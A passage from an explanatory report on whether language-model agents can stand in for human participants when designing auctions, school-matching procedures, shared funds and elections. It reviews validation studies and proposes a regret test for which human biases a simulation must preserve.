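The nine models behaved very differently on the lattice, with Qwen3 32B (2025) cooperating the most. Llama 4 (2025) came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. The best of nine models will tend to look good on the measure used to pick it, so Llama 4's average on the lattice is not much of a test, and its other results are more informative.

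The table shows the average share of rounds in which participants cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation of that share across participants.

| | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
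| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

The agents' group results were fairly similar to the human ones. Cooperation dropped in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among people. With fixed neighbours, cooperation among the agents was about the same on both networks. The averages were within 10 points of the human averages in every condition.

But the averages also show a treatment effect, which matters more to a designer. Reshuffling neighbours reduced human cooperation by 7.6 points on the lattice and 8.3 on the uneven network. Among Llama 4's agents, it reduced cooperation by 5.3 points on the lattice but increased it by 4.7 on the uneven network. A designer relying on the simulation to decide whether to keep neighbours together on an uneven network would have got the wrong answer, even though the simulated average for the reshuffled uneven network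 was the closest of the four to its human counterpart.

### Agents that were too alike

On the lattice with fixed neighbours, cooperation rates varied about two and a half times as much among people as among the agents. A person one standard deviation above the average cooperated in 54 percent of rounds, and a person one below it in 20 percent. For the agents, the figures were 36 and 22 percent.

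The simulated players' spread of 0.069 is close to what identical players would show by chance. If every player had a 29 percent chance of cooperating in each of 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a spread of about 0.064. The human group, by contrast, included people with clearly different habits. Neither varying the randomness of the models' answers nor giving them three different personas made much difference. Qwen3 32B's agents were also too uniform.

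The researchers also measured the distance between the human and simulated distributions. For groups of equal size, this means ranking the people and the agents separately from least to most cooperative, pairing those with the same rank, and averaging the differences within pairs. They then calculated the same distance for imaginary players who all decide whether to cooperate by tossing the same biased coin, weighted to match the human average.

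The coin-tossers were closer to people than Llama 4 was on the uneven network with fixed neighbours (0.074 against 0.091) and on the reshuffled lattice (0.125 against 0.136), but not on the reshuffled uneven network (0.126 against 0.109). On the fixed lattice, even the best version of the simulation scored 0.081, hardly better than the coin-tossers' 0.085.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that chance could largely explain the differences between people on the fixed lattice, but this seems doubtful. Over 50 rounds, coin-tossers with the human average would have a spread of about 0.068, while people had a spread of 0.170. The similar distances more likely mean that the simulation and the coin-tossers missed the human pattern by about the same amount.

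### How participants reacted to their neighbours

The study's strictest test concerned conditional cooperation, which is how a participant's choice depends on her own last choice and her neighbours'. Among people, the chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated. The line differed between people who had just cooperated and people who had just defected.

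The agents also responded to their neighbours, but often more steeply than people did and not in a straight line. On the fixed lattice, the curve for agents that had just defected sloped the opposite way to people's. The agents' average error on this lattice was 22 percentage points after defecting and 39 after cooperating. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times and got much the same curves, so the mismatch was not due to chance.

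A designer relies on these reactions if, say, she wants to seat generous players next to hesitant ones. She would be predicting people's reactions from Llama 4's, which are different.

In the original experiment, some people seemed to have no stable strategy or to play at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced 20 percent of the agents with players who chose at random. On the fixed lattice, this raised the correlation between human and simulated cooperation over time from 0.61 to 0.69, and the correlation between their round-to-round changes from 0.28 to 0.47. The uneven network with fixed neighbours showed similar gains.

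The results with reshuffled neighbours were mixed. The average error on the lattice fell from 7.4 to 4.6 points, but the correlation over time weakened on both networks. The distribution of individual behaviour moved closer to the human one on the reshuffled lattice and slightly further from it on the fixed uneven network.

The random players also reduced the errors in conditional cooperation. On the fixed lattice, the average error for players who had just cooperated fell from 39 to 25 points. Some of this drop would occur even if the language models played exactly as before. Random players cooperate half the time, so making them 20 percent of the group raises an average cooperation rate of 0.29 to about 0.33. They would then be about 30 percent of the players who had just cooperated, and because they ignore their neighbours, they flatten the group's conditional cooperation curve. Ferraz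 de Arruda and colleagues do not claim that this fixes the model, and they accept that noise alone does not reproduce how people decide.

### The reply from prediction

Defenders of simulation can answer that a designer needs good forecasts rather than explanations, so a model's inner workings hardly matter if it reliably predicts how people respond to changes.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, provides the best evidence for this. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) play simulated Americans who read the same material and answered the same questions, and used the difference between its answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. These predictions had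 a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which was as high as the correlation for human forecasters or higher.

*Nature* published a later version, led by Ashokkumar. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article in the German newspaper taz, it appeared in July 2026 and included more than 119,000 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The model cannot have been reproducing those results from memory, although it may have been drawing on similar older ones.

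This is much better evidence for a designer than a matching total, because it concerns how behaviour changes. A simulation whose agents decided by coin toss would do badly on any set of experiments that included fines.

A correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, so exaggerating every prediction by the same factor doesn't change it. If two messages raise support for a policy by 2 and 4 points, predictions of 4 and 8 are perfectly correlated with the real effects. GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, and taz notes that human forecasters exaggerated in the same way. A designer could still pick the better message, but if it costs more, she might pay for it expecting twice the benefit she gets.

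The correlation is also weaker evidence about close comparisons than it may seem. If effects and predictions both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.85 means the predictions put about 82 percent of randomly chosen pairs in the right order. Many of those pairs come from experiments on different subjects, but a designer usually compares versions of one rule. The effects of those versions are likely to be closer together and so harder to rank.

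GPT-4 was predicting survey experiments, in which each person reads something and answers questions about it alone, without playing against anyone or learning from earlier rounds. According to taz, its predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies that included field experiments, although pooled expert forecasts were only about as accurate as GPT-4's there.

The effect of one rule can also depend on another. A fine might raise contributions when everyone can see who gave what but do little when nobody can. Statisticians call this an interaction. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions.

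*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts the correlation of 0.85. It objects to using simulations in place of human subjects, but not to using them for forecasts or hypotheses. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, takes a similar view and suggests that researchers use such forecasts alongside pilot studies. He notes that the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

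So the two sides disagree less than it seems. A designer choosing which of ten messages to test on people can rely on GPT-4's record with similar messages. If she wants to predict how people will behave under a new way of dividing a shared fund, that record covers neither the game nor the kind of change, and she needs some other reason to believe the forecast. The critics' demand for evidence about why people act applies much more to this prediction than to choosing messages.

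Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They think researchers can overcome the main obstacles, which they call "five tractable challenges".

### What the critics would accept as evidence

The critics want researchers to begin by stating their assumptions. Zhao and colleagues offer a four-level scale and a checklist for this, which distinguish a simulation's ability to reproduce a result from the plausibility of how it does so. For example, a researcher who simulates the fine would have to say which part of the simulation represents the gain from defecting and how that gain affects a player's choice. Otherwise nobody can check whether real players have such a gain or respond to it that way.

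*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes changing the supposed cause and measuring what happens, checking that the effect holds across models and wordings, and checking that events happened in the right order. In the shared fund, if agents give less because others gave less, showing them higher contributions should make them give more. Agents should also cut their contributions only after seeing someone else do so.

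Li and Tao (2026) warn in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that researchers sometimes represent a new rule only as an extra instruction to the agents. If a fine works on people by changing what they earn, the simulation has to change what the agents earn, because telling them that defection is now discouraged tests how they respond to an instruction.

Checking several wordings matters because some models are very sensitive to them. Ye (2026), in *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits*, reports that small changes in the format of the persona and the description of the game moved cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by up to 76 percentage points in one leading model. The same change moved another model by 1 point. A plausible fine is unlikely to have an effect larger than 76 points, so a designer using the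 sensitive model could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the rule.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues want simulations compared with people at three levels: the group's behaviour over time, the spread between individuals, and how each participant responds to their situation. A match at one level is little evidence of a match at the others. For example, GPT-4.1 mini often elected the same leaders as human groups but did not share their preference for men. Wu and colleagues attribute such mismatches to language models' tendency to behave like an "average persona". Giving a model information about a particular person may not solve this. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which such "digital twins" failed to reproduce the views of the people they represented.

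Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, add that a language model used to explain behaviour should do better than a simple rule that doesn't use a language model. Llama 4 often did no better than a biased coin at reproducing the spread between individuals.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how researchers set up their simulations. PIMMUR stands for six requirements.

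| Principle | What it requires | An example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, thinking style and values | Every agent is a copy of one model with the same default prompt |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what particular others do | The prompt simply says that ten others chose A |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | Agents only rephrase the message they were given |
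| Minimal control | The prompt describes the situation and the possible actions | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell which hypothesis is under test | The game is a famous experiment that the model recognises |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | Researchers compare them only with a mathematical model |

Zhou and colleagues examined 42 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found enough detail to judge 34 of them. Only three met all six requirements. When they repeated five well-known simulations under stricter conditions, several of the reported group effects disappeared or reversed.

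The requirement of minimal control is awkward for a designer interested in human bias. The easiest way to get simulated bidders to overbid is to tell them to, but then their overbidding shows only that they follow instructions.

It is also hard to keep a model from recognizing the experiment. Zhou and colleagues showed the instructions from the 34 studies to five models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, and asked them to guess what each study was about. The models were right 47.6 percent of the time. This probably overstates the problem somewhat, since a model that can name an experiment when asked may not be using that knowledge while it plays. The obvious precautions may not be enough. Calling the choices GREEN and BROWN hides the words "cooperate" and "defect", but the payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 could still identify the game.

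Researchers have not agreed on any of these standards. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, another ICML position paper, says that researchers rarely share evaluation methods across disciplines and calls for common benchmarks and open data.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a way to use simulations without knowing why the agents act as they do. They prefer to measure a simulation's error on some human data and correct for it. Suppose a large simulation predicts that a fine will raise cooperation by 20 points. In a small trial, cooperation rises by 12 points among people and 18 among their simulated counterparts. Subtracting that 6-point error from the original prediction gives a corrected estimate of 14 points. Many researchers instead adjust prompts or retrain a model until it seems interchangeable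 with people, but this cannot rule out a systematic error.

Under stated assumptions, this can give a more precise estimate for the same money than a trial with people alone. But the trial has to include the fine. If the designer measured the error only under the old rule, she would be assuming that it stays the same under the new one. That assumption fails for the coin-tossers, who match the split population exactly before the fine and are off by 50 points after it.

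## Which biases change the choice of rules

A designer only has to worry about the differences between simulated and real groups that would lead her to choose a worse rule. No simulated group will match people in every respect, and if she measured every mismatch in human trials, she would save nothing by simulating.

### The regret test

The designer must preserve a human bias if getting it wrong would make her choose a rule that does appreciably worse with real people. Her loss is

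regret = value of the best rule for people – value of the rule the simulation picks

with both values measured on people. The value is whatever she wants from the rule, such as revenue, stable school assignments or a well-funded pot. Decision theorists have long used regret to compare choices, but its use here as a test for simulated participants is this report's own synthesis. The simulation's forecasts don't appear in the formula, because a wrong forecast does harm only if it changes the choice.

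Suppose a seller runs second-price auctions with three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. On average, the highest value is $75 and the second-highest is $50. If everyone bids as theory recommends, a second-price auction brings in the second-highest value, which averages $50. In a first-price auction, the winner bids two thirds of her value, so the average revenue is two thirds of $75, which is also $50.

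Now assume that people bid 20 percent above the theoretical bid in first-price auctions and 8 percent above it in second-price ones. The simulated bidders behave like people in first-price auctions but bid 10 percent too low in second-price ones.

| | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Gain from switching to first-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| People | $60 | $54 | $6 |
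| Simulated bidders | $60 | $45 | $15 |

The simulation ranks the formats correctly. But if switching costs the seller $10 per sale, she will switch expecting to be $5 better off and end up with $50 per sale instead of $54, a regret of $4.

The simulated bidders' error changes her decision only if switching costs between $6 and $15. At $5, switching would be profitable with human bidders too, and at $20 it would be unprofitable with either group.

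The seller can work out how large a bias would have to be to change her decision, even though she cannot calculate her regret exactly without trying both formats on people. If switching costs $10 and first-price auctions bring in $60, she should switch only if second-price auctions bring in less than $50, which would require people to underbid. Experiments have repeatedly found that people overbid, so she can stay with the second-price format without knowing by how much. If switching costs $5, she breaks even when people overbid by 10 percent. The assumed figure of 8 percent is close enough to that to make the decision uncertain, but if it is correct, the wrong choice would cost her only $1 per sale.

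Whether a loss is appreciable depends on the cost of avoiding it. Suppose a study with human bidders would cost $15,000. A regret of $4 per sale would justify the study over 100,000 sales, where it adds up to $400,000, but not over 1,000 sales, where it adds up to $4,000.

### Theories that start from a mistake

Behavioural mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for good rules for people who make mistakes. Li's obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are for people who have trouble reasoning through what others might do. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) mentions several related theories, including Pycia and Troyan's series of simplicity standards, which build on Li's, and other economists' work on applicants who especially dislike losses.

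In 2014, Geoffroy de Clippel asked which outcomes a designer can bring about when people's choices do not follow from any fixed ranking of the options, for instance because adding a third option changes which of the first two they pick. Vincent Crawford has studied trade between people who reason only a few steps about what the other will do. One trader might assume that the other acts without any strategy, while a slightly more sophisticated trader expects the other to make that assumption. The best trading rule for such people can differ from the best one for traders who predict each other correctly.

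When one of these theories shows that a mistake changes the best rule, a designer has reason to check that her simulated participants make it. She usually can't learn from the theory alone how much worse her chosen rule would perform if they didn't, because that depends on how common and how harmful the mistake is.

*Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* argues that researchers have clearly established that people make basic mistakes in school and college admissions, but that most of the field does not yet treat these mistakes as central to its daily work. The paper expresses hope that this will change. The regret test suggests that only some of these mistakes should become central, since even a common mistake can leave the best rule unchanged.

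### One decision in each of four settings

The test separates human biases that a simulation must keep from those that don't affect the decision. It also identifies biases the designer must remove, which the model has but people don't. A bias can matter for one decision and not another, so the table lists a specific decision for each setting.

| Decision | Human bias to keep | Human bias that makes no difference | Model bias to remove |
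|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a seller should switch from second-price to first-price auctions | Overbidding that differs between the formats | Small errors by bidders too far behind to affect the price | Underbidding in second-price auctions |
| Whether students should submit a list or apply to one school at a time | Misreporting that becomes rarer when they apply one at a time | Leaving out a school that would have rejected the student anyway | Near-perfect honesty under both procedures |
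| How much of a shared fund to return to a rich contributor | The point at which she stops contributing | A liking for round numbers, if the rule treats every coin alike | Staying in the fund however little it returns |
| Whether members must volunteer to become candidates | Capable members' reluctance to stand | Everyone overstating their willingness equally | A difference in skill between men and women that people do not show |

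Experiments such as Kagel and Levin's provide evidence that people overbid in this kind of auction, but Shah and colleagues found the opposite tendency in several language models. A government that only wanted a licence to go to the company that values it most could ignore overbidding if every company overbid by the same proportion.

### Misreporting in school and hospital matching

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 American medical students who had good reason to understand deferred acceptance, because they had just submitted their rankings to the real medical match. Each student ranked five imaginary hospitals and received a gift card, worth up to $50, whose value depended on where deferred acceptance placed her. Every hospital might accept her, so any ranking other than the honest one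 lowered her expected payment.

Even so, 23 percent of the students misreported. About two thirds of these listed all five hospitals but in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out. Misreporters earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for honest students. Misreporting did not cause the whole difference, because the researchers had assigned some students low test scores, and those students misreported more often and would have had worse matches anyway.

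Such mistakes affect whether a designer should ask students for a complete list of schools. Under iterative deferred acceptance, students apply to one school at a time and see the result before applying again. Zhang describes an experiment in which Bó and Hakimov found that this produced stable outcomes significantly more often than submitting lists did, because more students applied to their favourite among the schools still open to them. Simulated students who were always honest would get the same places either way, so a designer relying on them would see the inconvenience of the extra rounds but not the benefit.

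The choice between ordinary deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted variant is a clearer case, because Hoshino and colleagues compared AI agents with people under both. The table shows the share of truthful rankings in markets where participants could gain by lying under the variant. The agents' figures are averages for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Ordinary deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted variant |
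|---|---|---|
| People | about 55% | about 70% |
| Agents | 95% | 87% |

A designer who wants as many honest rankings as possible should choose the variant for people, but the agents would lead her to choose the ordinary procedure, because the variant makes people more honest and the agents less honest. Her regret would be 15 percentage points of honesty. The agents' high level of honesty alone would not have misled her, since she would have chosen correctly if they had been 20 points more honest than people under both procedures.

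The agents were acting on people's behalf, not imitating them, so this is not a failure. Honest rankings are also only a means to good assignments, and a designer might accept fewer of them to get better assignments.

Many real misreports do not change who gets which place. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, found that an appreciable share of applicants to Australian universities chose strategies that could never help them and might hurt them, but that most of these mistakes did not affect the applicants' results. For example, a student might leave out a course that requires a much higher exam score than hers. She would not have got in, so a simulation in which she lists it gives everyone the same place.

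That mistake matters if officials also use the lists to decide which schools to expand. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) warns that misreading why disadvantaged students don't rank selective schools can lead to the wrong policy. If they leave those schools out because they expect rejection, their lists understate how much they want to attend. A designer whose simulated students listed every school they liked would miss this problem.

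### Reactions to inequality in a shared fund

In the game Koster and colleagues studied, a rule trained on rational players drove the rich player away. The designer therefore needs to know how much the rich player will tolerate, and the direction of the simulation's error matters.

With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins again, the fund grows to 25.6 coins if everyone contributes everything. In this example, the real rich player accepts a loss of up to 2 coins per round and contributes nothing if she would lose more. The designer wants the poor players to receive as much as possible, so the designer should return 8 coins to the rich player and divide the rest among the poor players. The table shows what happens if the designer relies on a simulated rich player who tolerates larger or smaller losses than the real one.

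| Loss the simulated rich player accepts | Coins the rule returns to her | Coins each poor player gets among real people | Regret per poor player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Each poor player loses a third of a coin if the simulated rich player is 1 coin too impatient, but eight times as much if she is 1 coin too tolerant, because the real rich player then leaves. A designer who is unsure how people will react should therefore prefer simulated players who leave too early to ones who leave too late.

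Other habits matter only under certain rules. Most rich players in these games opened by giving none, half or all of their coins. Under a proportional rule, a designer could probably replace the people who gave half with agents whose contributions varied around half, because every coin earns the same return. But the rule that won the votes paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. If she is choosing between cutoffs of 45 and 55 percent for such a rule, her choice most affects the people who give exactly half.

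Conditional cooperation matters when the designer decides whether to keep groups together. In the network experiment, a designer who relied on Llama 4's agents to make that decision for the uneven network would have lost 8.3 points of cooperation.

### Self-promotion and deference in elections

In Qian and colleagues' leader elections, groups could choose only between the two members most willing to lead. A designer might make everyone a candidate instead, so a capable but modest member could still win.

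In the named groups, men rated their willingness 1.2 points higher than women did. The overall level of the ratings doesn't matter to this decision, because the same two people would stand if everyone's rating rose by the same amount. The simulation has to reproduce who holds back, and in particular whether the best members do.

In the named human groups, self-exclusion accounted for 5.0 points of the optimal leader gap. Making everyone a candidate could recover at most that much, and less if voters still passed over the modest members. Suppose the designer considered the drawbacks of a longer ballot equivalent to 3 points. The Gemini groups lost 4.3 points to self-exclusion, so they would show her that the change might be worth trying. The Claude groups had a total gap of only 2 points, so if she relied on them she would reject the change, with a regret of up to 2 points (5.0 minus 3).

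Voters' deference to confident members matters more to the decision whether to hide names. If the improvement among people was real, a designer who relied on GPT-4.1 mini or Claude for that decision would have had a regret of 3.8 points.

Gemma 3's agents scored higher on the leader's questions when they played men, and this model bias could also mislead the designer. In a simulation with that bias, a group that preferred men would appear to be choosing for competence, and a rule that corrected the preference would appear to do harm.

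### Differences between people

A simulation can have the right average and still mislead a designer because its participants are too alike. Boston, for example, used to assign students to schools by immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism. It resembles deferred acceptance, except that schools' acceptances are final in every round, so a student rejected by her first choice may find that her second choice is already full. Some families therefore put a safer school first.

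In the earlier example, Dana, Eli and Farah are competing for places at North, South and East, which have one seat each. Dana and Eli like North best, and Farah likes South best. Farah has the highest priority at North, and Dana has the highest priority at South. A strategic family here puts the school where its child has the highest priority at the top of its list. The table shows the results under the Boston mechanism.

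| Who is strategic | Dana | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | East (third choice) | North (first choice) | South (first choice) |
| Dana and Farah | South (second choice) | East (second choice) | North (second choice) |
| Only Dana | South (second choice) | North (first choice) | East (third choice) |

When both Dana and Farah are strategic, the result is the same as under deferred acceptance, so a designer who simulated only strategic families would see no reason to replace the Boston mechanism. If she simulated only honest families, she would see Dana lose out, but not that families could gain by gaming the system. With a mixed population, she would see why Farah's family would complain. Farah had the best claim to North but ended up at East because her family was honest and Dana's was strategic.

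Real applicants do differ in this way. *Allocating Students to Schools* reports that in one laboratory treatment, fewer than 14 percent of participants were truthful under the Boston mechanism, compared with 72 percent under deferred acceptance. Applicants can also strategize badly. In Boston, 13 percent of applicants listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 23 percent of those got no place in the main round. School officials in several cities had taken the large share of pupils who got their top-listed school as a sign of satisfaction. Evidence that families were listing schools strategically helped persuade Boston and Amsterdam to adopt deferred acceptance.

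Hoshino and colleagues' agents often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism and usually gained by it, but they knew everyone's preferences, which real families do not. In most of the markets, the Boston mechanism still produced stable assignments less often than deferred acceptance, so a designer would probably have chosen deferred acceptance anyway. But she would have learned little about the families who choose poor strategies under the Boston mechanism.

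Common checks on simulations can miss a lack of variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much behaviour varied. Most of those that checked found less variety in the simulations than among people. In a number-guessing game, for instance, GPT-4 chose 33, 50 and 66, which are popular answers among people, but picked other numbers much less often than people did.

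Some measures even give higher scores to uniform answers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which a language model's answers were, on average, more probable under the distribution of human answers than the answers of randomly chosen people were. A program that always gives the most common answer could do the same, though its answers never vary. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B. A randomly chosen person's answer has an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, while a program that always chooses A scores 60 percent.

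Lost variety can also make a rule look better than it is. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) warns that simulations without human noise may exaggerate how closely a group approaches the theoretical equilibrium, or misjudge who benefits. A designer has to check the spread of behavior when the result depends on who is at the extremes, as when one selfish player can empty a pool or one strategic family can displace an honest one. But the seller comparing average revenue in the first example needed only the average bids, because everyone overbid by the same proportion.

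### Stereotypes and measured behaviour

Researchers often try to create variety by giving each agent a demographic role, such as a retired teacher or a young man on a low income. Critics object that the model may then reproduce what people write about such a person rather than how such people behave. Hoshino et al. cite Bisbee et al. and Santurkar et al. as evidence that language models' answers exaggerate stereotypes.

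An exaggerated stereotype can change the choice of rules. Suppose a designer is deciding whether to reserve one of the two candidate places in each group for a woman. If her simulated men and women differ in willingness by 3 points, when the real difference is 1.2, she will overestimate how often capable women fail to become candidates. She may then adopt a rule whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

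The evidence from Qian and colleagues' elections is mixed. In the named groups, Claude's agents rated their willingness to lead only 0.8 points higher when they played men, understating the human difference. But their profiles also contained each person's survey answers, so the result is weak evidence about agents that receive only an age and a sex. Gemma's difference in quiz scores had no counterpart in the human results.

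The description of the setting can have a similar effect. Hoshino and colleagues' agents misreported more often as job seekers than as pupils or parents, especially those run on GPT-5.2, although the matching problems were the same. Real job seekers may be more strategic than parents, or the model may be reproducing a common belief that they are. The researchers did not compare people across the three settings, so a designer cannot tell which explanation is right.

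She can avoid some of this guesswork by basing the differences between agents on measured behaviour. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that misreporting was related to students' assigned scores, reasoning test results, overconfidence, the advice they had received and their trust in the hospitals. The misreporting rate fell from 28.6 percent in the second-lowest tenth of assigned scores to 14.0 percent in the second-highest. A simulated population with these rates would let her test, for example, whether extra guidance for weaker applicants is enough, which she could not do with a population that matched only the average rate.

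### What to maximise when choices are biased

To calculate regret, a designer has to say what makes one rule better than another. Economists often define a good rule as one that gives people what they choose. This definition is less helpful when those choices may be mistakes, a problem that behavioural welfare economics studies.

Suppose Dana values a place at North at 10 and a place at South at 7. Under deferred acceptance, she has a 10 percent chance of getting into North and is certain of South if North rejects her. If she cares only about which school she attends, an honest list is worth 7.3 to her on average and a list with South first is worth 7, so putting South first is a small mistake. But if a rejection from the school at the top of her list also upsets her as much as losing 2 points, the honest list is worth only 5.5, and she is right to put South first.

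*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) analyses students who deliberately misreport their preferences because of loss aversion. It accepts that other students misunderstand the procedure, and considers both explanations relevant in practice. Rees-Jones and Skowronek make the related point that deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for students who care about anticipation or disappointment, because honest reporting is not always best for them.

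A simulation could match the share of students who put South first without showing why they do it. The designer needs to know why, because the reason affects which rule is better for Dana. A format that leads her to be honest improves her prospects if she has misunderstood the procedure, but it may make her worse off if she is avoiding disappointment.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed an approach that treats people's choices as a guide to their welfare unless there is independent evidence that they misunderstood their options. A designer could apply this by explaining to Dana that a rejection from North would not weaken her claim to South. If Dana then puts North first, her earlier list was probably a mistake. If she understands the explanation and still puts South first, the designer has reason to respect her choice.

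Correcting a mistake can also hurt other people. *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College-Admissions Environment* (2017) found that at least 10 percent of Hungarian college applicants in 2013 passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars. When an applicant lost a waiver this way, someone else could receive it. These mistakes moved waivers from richer students to poorer ones and increased the number of people attending college. A clearer application form would prevent the mistakes but might reverse those effects. A designer who wants every applicant to get what she is entitled to should adopt the form, but one who cares most about access for poorer students might not.

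The shared-pool experiments raise the same problem. Players earned more under the learned rule but preferred the simple formula, so which choice causes regret depends on whether the designer maximises earnings or satisfaction.

She can calculate regret under each standard she considers defensible. If the same rule does best under all of them, she doesn't have to choose a standard. If different rules do best under different standards, as may happen for Dana, making the simulated students more realistic will not settle which rule to choose, because the standards differ on whether disappointment should count.

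## Whether human biases can be built into agents and last when the rules change

A designer who knows which biases affect her choice of rules still has to find simulated participants that have those biases. Off-the-shelf language models are poor candidates because developers train them to be helpful, which makes them less like people. Researchers have several ways to make the models more like people again, but have mostly tested these methods on questions and games close to the ones that supplied the human data. The designer needs agents whose biases still match people's after she changes the rules.

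### How training removes human errors

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The text includes people's mistakes, so a good predictor has to predict them too. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward the model for following instructions, giving answers that human raters like and, in reasoning models, reaching correct solutions. None of these rewards encourages the model to repeat an error that, say, 40 percent of people make.

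Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured the effect of the second stage. They collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and ran open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on them. For each response, they recorded the probability the model gave to what the person did. If a person overbids, a model that gave overbidding a 30 percent chance scores better than one that gave it 5 percent.

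The post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. These effects are small, but the loss from instruction training has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater confidence doesn't fully explain the loss. A model that had only become more confident would still pick people's most common response as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models picked it less often.

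### Where people agree and where they differ

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on a different task, forecasting how a whole group would answer a question. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, gambles and moral dilemmas. A perfect forecast scores 100, and one no better than assuming every answer is equally popular scores 0. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

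A model that leans heavily toward one answer scores well only when most people agree. Suppose 95 percent of people choose A on one question and 60 percent choose it on another, and a model forecasts 90 percent for both. On the first question, the model is off by 5 points and forecasting an even split would be off by 45, so the model scores about 89. On the second, the model is off by 30 points and an even split by only 10, so the model scores −200. The published scores are less extreme because the researchers average the even split's error over each dataset.

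Hu and colleagues found this pattern when they compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on questions where people were more divided. The effect changed sign at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two answers. Some of the biases that matter to a designer divide people more evenly than that. For example, in one experiment on deferred acceptance, about half of the participants ranked schools truthfully.

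Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B's SimBench score from 13.3 to 27.6, but the base version was the best predictor in the psychological transcripts. The two studies used different tasks. In SimBench, the tuned models stated percentages for a group, while in the transcripts, every model had to predict one person's next response given that person's earlier responses. Tuning may therefore make a model better at describing a group but worse at standing in for one of its members, which a model must do in a simulated auction.

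Models also predicted people's opinions better than their choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on one collection of opinion surveys but 5.5 on choices between gambles, which resemble bidding more closely.

### Agreeable and rational agents

Post-training may also make simulated groups too pleasant. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek hold conversations in invented roles, and compared these with conversations between paid volunteers. The simulated speakers were more positive, disagreed less and stayed longer on the first topic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became even more positive as groups grew beyond five members.

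In two post-training datasets, the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones. This is a plausible cause of the idealisation, but the evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train a model without such preferences. Some of the idealisation probably comes from the text the models first learned from. Between 27 and 62 percent of the characters the models invented were professionals, compared with about 10 percent of the world's workers. Professionals also make up 52 percent of occupation mentions in a large sample of books.

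The human conversations were small talk with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence of how people argue over money. But a designer should be wary of simulated committee members who rarely object, because almost any procedure will appear to help them agree.

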